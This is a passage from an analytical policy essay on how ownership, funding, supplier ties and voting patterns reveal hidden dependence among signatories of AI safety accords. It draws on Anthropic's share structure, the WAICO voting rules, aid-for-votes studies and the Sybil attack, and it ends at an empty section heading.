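Governments can own a developer, buy its products, license its exports or change the law. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in 2026, after the company refused to lift limits on military uses of Claude. Anthropic kept the limits and went to court. One signatory depends on another if refusing the other's demands would hurt it. Anthropic depended on the government in this sense, but the government did not control its decision.

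### Where the law draws the line

Company, competition and takeover law all have tests for when one party has power over another. Lawmakers wrote them for other purposes, and they produce different answers for the same pair of companies.

| Test | What it looks for | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | Power to outvote all other shareholders | More than 50% of the votes |
| Disclosure of owners | People with a large stake or another means of control | 25% of shares or votes |
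| Decisive influence, in EU merger law | Power to determine or block a company's strategic decisions | No fixed percentage |
| Material influence, in UK merger law | Ability to influence a company's commercial policy | Likely above 25%, possible at about 15% or even less |
| Acting in concert, in UK takeover law | Investors who cooperate to gain control | 30% of the votes between them |

Majority ownership is the simplest test and the easiest to avoid. A shareholder with 40% of the votes will usually win if the other shareholders are scattered and many don't vote. If holders of 75% of the votes attend a meeting, the 40% shareholder casts 53% of the votes there. Under European merger law, a shareholder that can expect to win such meetings has decisive influence. An investor that can veto the budget or the choice of senior managers also has it. The authorities only have to show that the investor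 could use its power, not that it has. In exceptional cases, a long-term supply contract combined with a shareholding can be enough to give decisive influence.

Britain's test of material influence covers smaller shareholdings. A holder of more than 25% of the votes can block the special resolutions that British companies need for major changes, so the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) normally presumes influence above that level. For smaller stakes, it also considers board seats, expertise and commercial ties. In 2020 it found that a 16% stake and a board seat would give Amazon material influence over Deliveroo, a food delivery company. It allowed the investment anyway because it did not expect the deal to harm competition.

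The CMA has applied this test to AI developers several times. In March 2025 it decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control. It treated Microsoft as having had material influence since 2019. OpenAI had also recently become less reliant on Microsoft for computing power. By this standard, Microsoft and OpenAI would count as dependent signatories, but not as affiliates.

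In two decisions in late 2024, the CMA considered whether Google and Amazon had acquired material influence over Anthropic. It found that Google had not. It didn't settle the question for Amazon, because Anthropic's British sales and its combined market share with Amazon were too small for the merger rules to apply. The decisions are therefore some evidence that Anthropic was independent of Google in 2024, but hardly any that it was independent of Amazon.

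The CMA also examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection, in which Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. In September 2024, it concluded that the deal amounted to a merger but did not harm competition. Inflection remained a separate company, listed under its own name on several accords, and a check of its shareholders alone would have missed the change.

The 25% line used in ownership registers is less helpful for an accord. It mainly serves to identify the people behind a company, for instance to prevent money laundering, and many of the investments that tie AI companies together are smaller. Takeover law also adds up the votes of investors who cooperate, or "act in concert". Three investors with 11% each would exceed the British threshold if they had even an informal understanding about how to gain control of the company. They would not be acting in concert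 if each voted in its own interest and they happened to agree.

Since no single test covers everything relevant to an accord, its members could use a test of decisive influence to identify affiliates and a test of material influence to identify signatories that are dependent but still separate. They would have to adapt the second test, because competition authorities ask whether an investor can influence what a company sells and on what terms, and an investor with little say over prices might still be able to sway a vote on safety.

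### Following a chain of shares

A sponsor can control a company while owning less than half of it. Suppose the sponsor owns 60% of company A, A owns 60% of company B, and every share has one vote. If B pays out $100 in profit, A receives $60, and the sponsor's share of that is $36. The sponsor still controls B because it chooses A's board, which casts A's votes and so chooses B's board.

Each further link reduces the sponsor's share of the profit but not its control. If B owns 60% of C and C owns 60% of D, the sponsor is owed just under 22% of C's profit and about 13% of D's. It bears the same share of D's losses, so if an accord cost D $100 million in delayed products, the sponsor would lose about $13 million. A sponsor can therefore add a signature or a vote cheaply by using a company at the end of a long chain.

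British disclosure rules follow the majority stakes along the chain and treat whatever a company holds as belonging to its majority owner. Someone who multiplied the percentages instead would find that the sponsor had less than half of B and less than a quarter of C, and might wrongly treat both as independent. Control does not pass along the chain if one link carries no votes. If A's 60% of B consisted of non-voting shares, the sponsor would still be owed $36 of every $100 but could not choose B's board through A.

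### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's share structure separates money from votes in this way. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. An amended version in November projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the sale and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both would hold only Class N shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that these shares have economic rights but generally no votes. American law usually lets such shareholders vote on changes to the rights of their own class, but that doesn't help them choose the board.

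Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and is held through a company belonging to the seven founders. Each founder who remains with the company has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of the seven can outvote the other three. The founders' ordinary shares and options came to about 1.7 billion at the end of September. Each dollar on the share price is worth about $1.8 billion to Google, which implies a stake of about 1.8 billion shares. Google would therefore own slightly more of Anthropic than all seven founders together, but have no say in general shareholder votes.

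Another special share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust probably matters more to an accord than the founders' share, because a company's board oversees its managers' decision to sign or withdraw. Its trustees are supposed to be independent and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and public policy. Under these arrangements, no other AI company controls Anthropic, and its signature should count separately from those of Amazon and Google.

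Amazon and Google could put pressure on Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over the next ten years, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. It also buys computing power from Google. Whether this gives Amazon leverage depends partly on how badly Amazon needs the revenue and how easily Anthropic could run more of its models elsewhere. Having two large suppliers makes Anthropic less vulnerable to pressure from either one, unless both want the same thing.

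Amazon is also a lender to Anthropic, because it made its early investments through notes that it can exchange for shares. Exchanging all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%, but it has chosen to stay within an ownership cap and keep the rest as notes. Threatening to demand repayment, as lenders often can, would make little sense here because the notes are worth far more as shares. The investors' notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), while Anthropic planned to sell its shares to the public at $70 to $78. At those prices, each dollar of notes was worth about $14 to $37 in shares.

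Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are so valuable that harming it would be expensive for them. Asianet Newsable puts Amazon's stake at roughly 5% of Amazon's market value and Google's at nearly 4% of its parent company's. Investments this large can make the investors' threats less credible, but they also give both companies a strong interest in Anthropic's profits, which a pause in development could reduce. Anthropic's managers would know this even if neither investor threatened them.

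Class N shares become ordinary voting shares when Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae. Neither company can gain votes by moving shares to a subsidiary, but either could sell to a buyer with similar views. Rules on acting in concert are meant to cover such arrangements. However, all the ordinary shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote, so a friendly buyer could not outvote the founders.

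### The ties among the White House signatories

No company that signed the White House Accord controls another. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Google's parent company, and the table shows who controls the other signatories.

| Signatory | Who controls it | Main ties to other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its founders and a trust | Google and Nvidia are investors and suppliers |
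| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Investor in Anthropic and SpaceX, supplier to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Buys chips from Nvidia |
| Nvidia | No single shareholder | Supplies chips to the other five, investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints its board | Nvidia is an investor and supplier |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Google and Nvidia are investors, and Nvidia is a supplier |

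The accord therefore has six separately controlled signatories, though the effective number is probably lower. Nvidia has ties to all the others. In November it agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public offering, according to Sostav. Google agreed to buy the same amount, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners also took part, for a total of $26 billion. Almost all of these companies make chips or rent out computing power, so they are also Anthropic's direct or indirect suppliers.

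Nvidia could in theory favour customers that took its side, because its chips have often been in short supply and it could sell a disobedient customer's share to another buyer. xAI, which has relied almost entirely on Nvidia, is more exposed to this pressure than Google, which designs its own chips, or Anthropic, which uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

Events in September 2026 are some evidence against strong pressure from Nvidia. Nadella did not sign the accord, though Huang asked him to and Microsoft is one of Nvidia's largest customers. Amodei called for the slowdown that Huang opposes, even though Anthropic needs Nvidia's chips. But the accord was mild, and neither man's position cost Nvidia anything immediately. A binding limit on training would reduce demand for chips and give Nvidia a much stronger reason to use whatever influence it has.

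The two large cloud companies that stayed out of the accord also have ties to its members. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, and Amazon invested in OpenAI in February 2026. Both companies also have stakes in Anthropic. If Microsoft and Amazon joined a stricter accord, the number of signatories would rise from six to eight, but the two new members would have a financial interest in how OpenAI and Anthropic voted.

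Ownership can also change after a company signs. X, Musk's social network, signed the Elections Accord, and xAI signed the Seoul commitments. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. The White House's December statement names SpaceX, so combining all three lists would give three names for what is now one corporate group.

Musk controlled X, xAI and SpaceX before those mergers, so the three were already affiliates. A check that looked only for a common parent company would have missed this, because the common owner was a person. The mergers did create one new tie. Google had bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015, so when SpaceX absorbed xAI, Google acquired an interest in another competing developer.

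### The World AI Cooperation Organization

States can't own shares in one another, so outsiders have to look at votes, money and what one government could withhold from another. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a useful test because China has done so much to create it. China proposed it in 2025 and hosts its headquarters in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement.

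WAICO is a treaty organisation rather than an AI safety accord, though addressing AI risks is one of its purposes. It plans to coordinate its members' rules and technical standards. If it did, a government that could direct the other members would have a great deal of influence over global AI policy.

The voting terms do not give China control. According to a blog post by Magliveras (2026), a Greek law professor, the Council, where members take decisions, can meet only if two-thirds of them attend. It must first seek consensus, and if that fails, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, at least 26 must attend, and 18 of those 26 could pass a proposal. At such a meeting, China would need 17 allies to pass a proposal and eight to block one. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough with the original 29 members, but 20 of them would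 have to attend, and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14.

China's position could be stronger at the start, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. If WAICO began work with three members, any two could outvote the third and settle the organisation's early rules before most founders had joined. Magliveras fears that such a small organisation would be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

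WAICO's funding terms leave more room for influence. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the UN's Universal Postal Union, with possible adjustments for their level of development. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its purposes. The details still have to be settled in the financial regulations. Magliveras's account mentions no limit on how much of the budget can come from one source.

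Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, notes that voluntary contributions made up over 75% of the World Health Organization's budget, and that donors could withdraw them at any time. Some observers thought the organisation was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. Curl recommends that an AI organisation be able to carry out its core work without any voluntary contributions. He also cites a proposal to cap any one donor's share of a programme's budget. If China ended up paying for most of WAICO's activities, it would have influence over the organisation that the voting rules don't show.

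Members may also depend on China outside the organisation, through trade, loans or technology. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* points out that most members have limited technological capabilities, and leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards. The July conference in Shanghai offered developing countries 5,000 places for AI training, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). These places would create pressure only if China could take them away from a government that voted against it, and if that government valued them more than its vote. They are probably too small a benefit to sway most countries. A loan that a government can't refinance, or a national computing system that only Chinese suppliers can maintain, would be much more serious.

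WAICO has almost no record yet, so there is no good evidence that its members decide separately or that they follow China. China hosts WAICO, but that does not prove that the members depend on China. A host can influence who attends meetings, but that rarely lets it decide how members vote. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who was due to address the United Nations in New York, so the General Assembly moved the session to Geneva and heard him there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes the agreement's description of WAICO as independent, but this does not prove independence because any sponsor would want that description.

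### American-led groups of states

The same scrutiny should apply to the American-led International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the US government convened in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine other members. It had no power to bind them. Each government paid for its own institute, and Curl puts the British institute's budget at £100 million and the American one's at $10 million. Kenya belonged to this network and later signed the WAICO agreement. Joining both suggests that Kenya was free to deal with either side, although a country that depended on both might have done the same.

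Amodei's proposed agreement among companies in democratic countries would probably give Washington more leverage than WAICO's agreement gives China. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the US government can restrict their export. A government that needed those chips could find it hard to reject an American proposal, even if the agreement gave it an equal vote and charged it nothing.

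American pressure doesn't always succeed. The United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, about 22% of the budget, after the organisation admitted Palestine in 2011, but UNESCO did not reverse its decision. Britain's refusal to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 is harder to interpret. The United States also declined to sign, while about 60 countries and organisations supported the declaration. The British government denied that it was following the United States and cited its own concerns about national security and global governance. That may well have been true, but a government that was following an ally would have given the same explanation.

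## How can hidden dependence be detected?

Dependent signatories claim to decide for themselves, just as independent ones do, so outsiders need evidence other than these claims. They can search records for owners, funders and shared staff, which can establish that a tie exists but rarely whether anyone has used it to influence a signatory. Studying behaviour, such as whether a sponsor's payments follow a signatory's votes, can suggest that someone has, but this requires many more votes than a young accord will hold.

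### Tracing owners

An investigator starts with the legal entity that signed the commitment and finds out who holds its shares and voting rights, then does the same for each owner. The chain ends at a government, a company with no dominant shareholder, or a beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the share register names someone else).

A campaign filing in California contains a short ownership chain. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) covers OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the group's operating companies. It lists OpenAI Global, LLC as a member with a 99% share, and Microsoft Corporation and OAI Corporation as the members of OpenAI Global. It doesn't give their shares or show who appoints OpenAI's board. A nonprofit foundation appoints the board, but someone who read only this form might think that Microsoft had a large say in running OpenAI. The documents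 that set out appointment rights are often private.

Ownership registers have other gaps. Under a 25% disclosure rule, a sponsor that owns 24% of a company does not have to be listed. A sponsor can also stay off the register by using nominees, who hold shares in their own names on its behalf, if they and the company keep quiet. Public access has also shrunk. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened national registers of beneficial owners to everyone, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. Even a complete register would omit loans, cloud contracts and model licences, through which AI companies would exert much of their pressure on each other. Tracing ownership is therefore better for finding affiliates than for finding signatories that are dependent but separately owned.

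### A coalition and its sponsor

Funding declarations are meant to fill some of these gaps, but they only help the people who see them. In January 2026, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media merged two competing California ballot measures on children's use of AI into one, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). OpenAI's role was public, and LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* named it as a co-sponsor and reported critics' fears that the measure would shield AI companies from existing consumer law. The campaign committee was called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, but its registered name, on the form OpenAI signed on 22 January, continues with the words "sponsored by OpenAI".

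The coalition also asked child-safety organisations for their support. Neither its messages to them nor the marketing on its website mentioned OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI*, which relays an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. The Standard described the coalition as entirely funded by OpenAI, which had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the measure. Several groups lent their names without knowing about the funding. Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* reports that at least two withdrew when they found out. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment.

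Anyone could have found the committee's sponsor in the state's campaign records, but the groups had no particular reason to look. Some news coverage would not have helped them. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, wording that suggests the coalition had existed without OpenAI. An accord could avoid this problem by printing each signatory's main funders beside its name and telling every potential signatory who is paying for the campaign to recruit it.

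The groups that endorsed the coalition's proposals did not depend on OpenAI, and two of them showed their independence by withdrawing. Those two endorsements were still poor evidence of support, because the groups gave them without knowing a fact that later changed their minds. A verifier should therefore ask what signatories knew when they signed, as well as who owns and funds them.

Some funding never has to appear in a declaration. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums), has an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, that need not name its donors. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that in May 2026 the nonprofit's director, Nathan Leamer, told a reporter that four entities funded the project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". A Leading the Future spokesman replied that neither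 it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI also denied funding the nonprofit.

Both accounts could be sincere. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, and OpenAI insists that this was a personal donation. Leamer, whose group gets its money from the super PAC, may have thought of that money as OpenAI's. The company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also advised on setting up the super PAC, though he says he is no longer involved. A declaration limited to corporate payments would omit the Brockmans' money and Lehane's advice. One that covered executives' personal donations would include the money, but it would also include gifts unrelated to the company.

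### Shared directors, addresses and advisers

Two organisations with mostly the same directors are unlikely to disagree for long. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of OpenAI, found in October 2026 that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. If the foundation and the company both signed an accord, readers should count them as one signatory.

Rivals are less likely to share directors, because American antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors. A sponsor would more likely place a former employee on the board or ask for the right to observe its meetings. Microsoft had a non-voting observer at OpenAI until July 2024, and a search for shared directors would have missed that tie. Such a search can also exaggerate dependence, since professional directors sit on several boards and may not take instructions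 from anyone.

Shared addresses produce even more false matches. The California coalition's filing lists a suite in a Sacramento office building and an email address at a law firm. Other organisations that list the same suite may share only a law firm with the coalition.

Shared advisers are better evidence, but they indicate coordination rather than control. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states used the same counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. No state can order another to sue, so each attorney general must have chosen to take part. But the eight complaints are weaker evidence that the claims are sound than eight separately written ones would be.

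An accord's signatories all sign the same text, so an investigator would have to compare other documents, such as their safety frameworks or the amendments they propose. If these contained identical paragraphs, the investigator would have reason to ask who drafted them. It might have been a sponsor, or an industry body or law firm that all the signatories hired.

### Aid to members of the Security Council

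Governments seldom record that they have traded a vote for money, so economists have looked for signs of such trades in aid budgets. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses the fact that ten of the UN Security Council's 15 seats are held by temporary members, which must leave after two years. If other governments are paying for a temporary member's vote, the aid it receives should rise when it joins and fall when it leaves.

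The study compared each developing country with itself in other years, adjusting for worldwide and regional changes in aid. The data cover American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001. The estimated average increase from a seat on the council was 59% for American aid and 8% for UN aid. The American estimate is only marginally significant, and the UN estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

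The extra aid depended heavily on how much the votes mattered, which Kuziemko and Werker measured by counting *New York Times* articles about the Security Council. In the third of years with the least coverage, members received essentially no extra American aid. In the third with the most, their American aid rose by nearly 170% and their UN aid by 53%. For the typical developing country, that meant an extra $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN.

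Vote buying best explains both the timing of the extra aid and the difference between quiet and busy years. Aid returned roughly to its old level within two years after the term ended. If the seat had brought more aid by drawing attention to the country's needs, aid should have stayed high, because those needs would remain. Aid was also not rising before the election, as it should have been if the country's growing influence had won it both the seat and the money. Countries begin campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they could not have arranged to serve during a crisis.

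The money did not all come directly from Washington. Among the five largest UN aid agencies, only the children's fund, UNICEF, paid significantly more to council members in busy years, an increase of 63%. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. JOP Blog's *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies* summarises a later study, which found that direct American aid rose only for council members allied with the United States. The study suggests that money for less friendly members might go through the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has a say in spending. Someone investigating an AI accord should look beyond a sponsor's own payments to any foundations, funds and industry bodies it influences.

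Kuziemko and Werker studied payments rather than votes because the votes were hard to interpret. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid. Governments also tend to know the result before they call a vote, so most resolutions pass unanimously, and those that would fail, such as the 2003 proposal to authorise the invasion of Iraq, never reach a vote. Kuziemko and Werker's results suggest that the United States thought it was worth paying council members, but don't prove that the payments changed any votes.

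### Votes on whaling

Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, objected that extra aid to council members might reward their prominence rather than their votes. He instead studied the International Whaling Commission, where the votes themselves were informative. The commission deals with a single issue, any country can join for a modest fee, and each member has one vote. Since 1982, Japan had consistently supported commercial whaling, while Britain, France and the United States had opposed it. Dippel could therefore see which donors each aid recipient sided with.

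He used the commission's votes from 1991 to 2006 and counted a country as pro-whaling in any year when it voted with Japan more than 75% of the time. He then compared changes in Japanese aid with changes in aid from the other three donors. A country that was simply becoming better connected should have received more from all four. If donors were reacting to votes, a country that joined the pro-whaling side should have received more from Japan but not from Japan's opponents.

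Japanese aid showed no upward trend before a country joined the pro-whaling side. One year afterwards it was about $9 per person higher, and from the second year it stayed about $18 higher. In a country of 100,000 people, roughly Grenada's population, the $18 increase comes to $1.8 million a year. Grenada and four other small Caribbean states had the most influence on the result, so it may not apply to larger countries.

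The evidence of punishment by the other donors is weaker. Their aid to a country was about $15 a head lower one year after it joined Japan's side, but that aid had already been falling for three or four years. Once Dippel allowed for that trend, the fall after joining disappeared from his full sample, although it remained in a narrower comparison among existing members. Some countries may have turned to Japan because their Western aid was falling. Similarly, an AI developer that changes sides in an accord shortly after losing an investor may have done so because it needed a new sponsor, rather than because that sponsor ordered it to.

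Dippel's comparison is good evidence that Japan rewarded countries for taking its side. It cannot show that they would have voted differently without the money, since a donor may also reward countries that already agree with it. Their lack of a whaling industry does not show this either. Landlocked Mongolia and Mali voted with Japan, but landlocked Switzerland and Luxembourg voted against it without receiving aid.

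An investigator could run similar tests on an AI accord, using investments, cloud discounts, chip deliveries and grants in place of aid. If the accord had a council whose seats rotated among the signatories, the investigator could check whether a sponsor's support for each company rose while that company held a seat. If two rival suppliers wanted opposite results from a vote, the investigator could check whether each gave more to companies that voted its way. But companies rarely publish the terms of such deals, and an accord with six signatories would take decades to produce as much data as these studies used. A single coincidence proves very little, such as Microsoft's investment in G42 a month before both companies signed the Seoul commitments, which also had an obvious commercial purpose.

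### Voting records in a small accord

Suppose two independent members each vote yes 90% of the time. They both vote yes on 81% of motions and both vote no on 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. The chance that they agree on ten votes in a row is 0.82^10, or about 14%. An accord with six such members has 15 pairs, so on average about two pairs would have identical records after ten votes, even if no member depended on another.

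Closely contested votes are more useful. Two members who each voted yes half the time, independently, would have about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing on ten votes in a row. But an accord may have few such votes, because members usually negotiate until they agree or drop the proposal, as the Security Council does. A careful sponsor could also tell a company it controls to vote the other way whenever the result was certain.

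If a company votes against its suspected sponsor when the sponsor needs its vote, the sponsor does not have complete control. An investigator learns more from one such vote than from many unanimous ones.

### Calculating the effective number of signatories

Suppose an investigator has somehow measured how closely the signatories' judgements are linked. The effective number of signatories is then

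n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of signatories and r is the average correlation between two signatories' judgements. When r is 0, one signatory's errors about the accord reveal nothing about another's. When r is 1, they all make the same errors.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judgement has an error with variance v, the average of n independent judgements has an error with variance v/n. When the errors have correlation r, this rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because the errors tend to be in the same direction and so cancel out less. The effective number is the number of independent judgements whose average would be equally accurate. Survey statisticians make the same adjustment when they interview several people in one neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

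| Signatories | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1 |

Twenty signatories with an average correlation of r = 0.3 provide about as much information as three independent ones. Adding another 980 with the same average correlation would barely help, because the effective number of independent signatories cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

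In the first section's example, where one of six companies copied another half the time, the effective number was 5.4. The correlation there is 0.5 for one of the 15 pairs and zero for the rest, so r averages 0.033 and the formula gives 5.1. The figures differ because the earlier calculation measured how much an outsider learns when all six companies sign, while the formula measures the accuracy of their average judgement, whether they say yes or no. In practice, neither figure is precise enough to justify a decimal place.

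Estimating r from votes is risky, because independent members also tend to vote alike when some proposals are better than others. Suppose half of all proposals are sound, and each member, judging alone, supports 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the rest. Any two members' votes will then have a correlation of about 0.17. If an investigator put this figure into the formula, twenty independent signatories would appear to count as fewer than five. The r in the formula has to exclude agreement that comes from the quality of the proposals, and outsiders can rarely measure that quality.

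An average correlation also does not show who depends on whom. Suppose that one sponsor controls 11 of 20 signatories and the other nine are independent. The average correlation is about 0.29, and the formula gives an effective number of about three. But an investigator who knew which 11 belonged together could count them as one, leaving ten independent judgements. Identifying the bloc's members therefore more than triples the information that outsiders can get from the same list.

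### A thousand employees of a few companies

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement, had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Of the first twenty signatories displayed, eight work at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines. Most of these twenty are senior, so they may not be typical of the whole list.

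The signers' judgements are probably correlated. Colleagues see the same unreleased models, own shares in the same company and talk to one another. Dario Amodei also signed, which may have made signing easier for Anthropic's employees. Nobody appears to have estimated r for this group, so its effective number is unknown. By the formula, though, even an r of about 0.009 would mean that the 1,171 signatures carry only as much information as 100 independent ones.

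The statement's signatories also show signs of independent thought. They came from competing companies, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. More than 1,200 people had signed by the time The Decoder published *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*, and some disagreed about what they wanted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned approach would be better than a panicked one.

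The list is far stronger evidence than a handful of signatures would be that people who build frontier models are worried about the pace of development, though nobody can say exactly how many signatures it should count as. It is much weaker evidence that companies would accept a slowdown, because adding more employees doesn't add another separately controlled company.

### False identities

Computer scientists have studied a more extreme form of the problem, in which one party pretends to be many. In peer-to-peer networks, where computers work together without a central server, a user may protect a file by storing copies on several machines. This fails if all the machines secretly belong to one attacker. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that such an attack is always possible without a trusted authority to check identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

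One defence he considers is to give every machine a task that uses up its resources, such as a hard puzzle. But an attacker with ten times the minimum resources can solve ten puzzles and pass as ten machines. The tests must also run at the same time, or the attacker can reuse the same resources under as many names as it likes. An AI accord that admitted any company able to carry out a training run of a certain size would have the same weaknesses. A developer with ten times the required computing power could enter ten subsidiaries. If inspectors visited the subsidiaries on different days, the developer could show them the same data centre each time.

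Another defence is to let existing members vouch for new ones. Douceur shows that once an attacker controls enough members to approve an applicant, it can admit an unlimited number of false ones. If an accord needed two members to vouch for each applicant, a sponsor that controlled two signatories could add as many shell members as it wanted. Even an attacker with no allies can get in more than once if members don't coordinate their checks. If 12 honest members checked applicants at different times and any three could approve one, a single company could present a different name to each group of three and get in four times.

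Companies are easier to identify than anonymous computers because they have registration numbers, officers and offices. But a company registry certifies only that each company exists as a separate legal entity. It will register ten companies for the same owner, and their certificates don't show that one person decides for all ten. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says that trusted certification is the only approach that could completely prevent one party from posing as several, but that Douceur does not explain how the certifying authority would ensure that each party gets only one identity. An accord would need somebody outside the membership to trace owners and examine contracts, which raises the question of who has the authority to demand those records.

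### Honest members who agree

A check strict enough to catch a careful sponsor will also cast suspicion on innocent companies. After critics opposed its move toward a for-profit structure, OpenAI used subpoenas to find out who was funding several small advocacy groups. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to learn whether their backers had stakes in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. One reason for suspecting a link to Elon Musk was that the chair of one group, CANI, lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street, formerly Tesla Street.

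O'Leary's question was fair, and she later signed the California form that named OpenAI as a sponsor. But the matching name was worthless as evidence, and small organisations had to answer legal demands from a much larger one. The groups denied any ties to Musk. One of them, Encode, later helped organise the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's own chief scientist signed it, so evidently the company's critics were not the only people who shared some of Encode's concerns.

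Identical voting records can be just as misleading, because most pairs of companies are independent. Suppose an investigator initially sees a 5% chance that one particular member controls another, and the two then agree on ten votes in a row. A controlled pair would always do so, while the independent pair in the earlier example would do so 14% of the time. The probability of control rises to only about 28%, so the two are still probably independent. After 25 identical votes it would reach 88%, but only if nothing else made them vote alike. Two developers with similar products and customers could easily agree that often without speaking to each other.

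An investigator can reduce this risk by writing down before a vote what each company would probably want, given its business. If a small developer that rents all its computing power votes for a rule that would raise its costs and help its supplier, that is more suspicious than a vote for cheaper audits. The developer may still have a good reason, such as concern about safety, and should have a chance to give it before anyone publishes an accusation.

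Asking every signatory for the same information about owners, funders and major suppliers would be fairer than waiting for suspicious votes before asking, because nobody would be singled out. It would also burden signatories, particularly small ones and nonprofits whose donors want privacy. That burden is easier to justify where members vote on binding standards than where each company has only promised to hire an auditor. In either case, voting patterns are a good reason to ask for a contract or a list of funders, but a poor basis for announcing that one signatory controls another.

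## Who should be admitted, and when do two members count as one?

If anyone can join an organisation and vote, a sponsor can steer it without hidden ties by recruiting enough new members to win. Standards bodies, where companies agree on technical rules for their products, have dealt with this problem for decades. Their membership rules are probably the best model for an AI accord whose signatories make decisions jointly.

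### Steel against plastic

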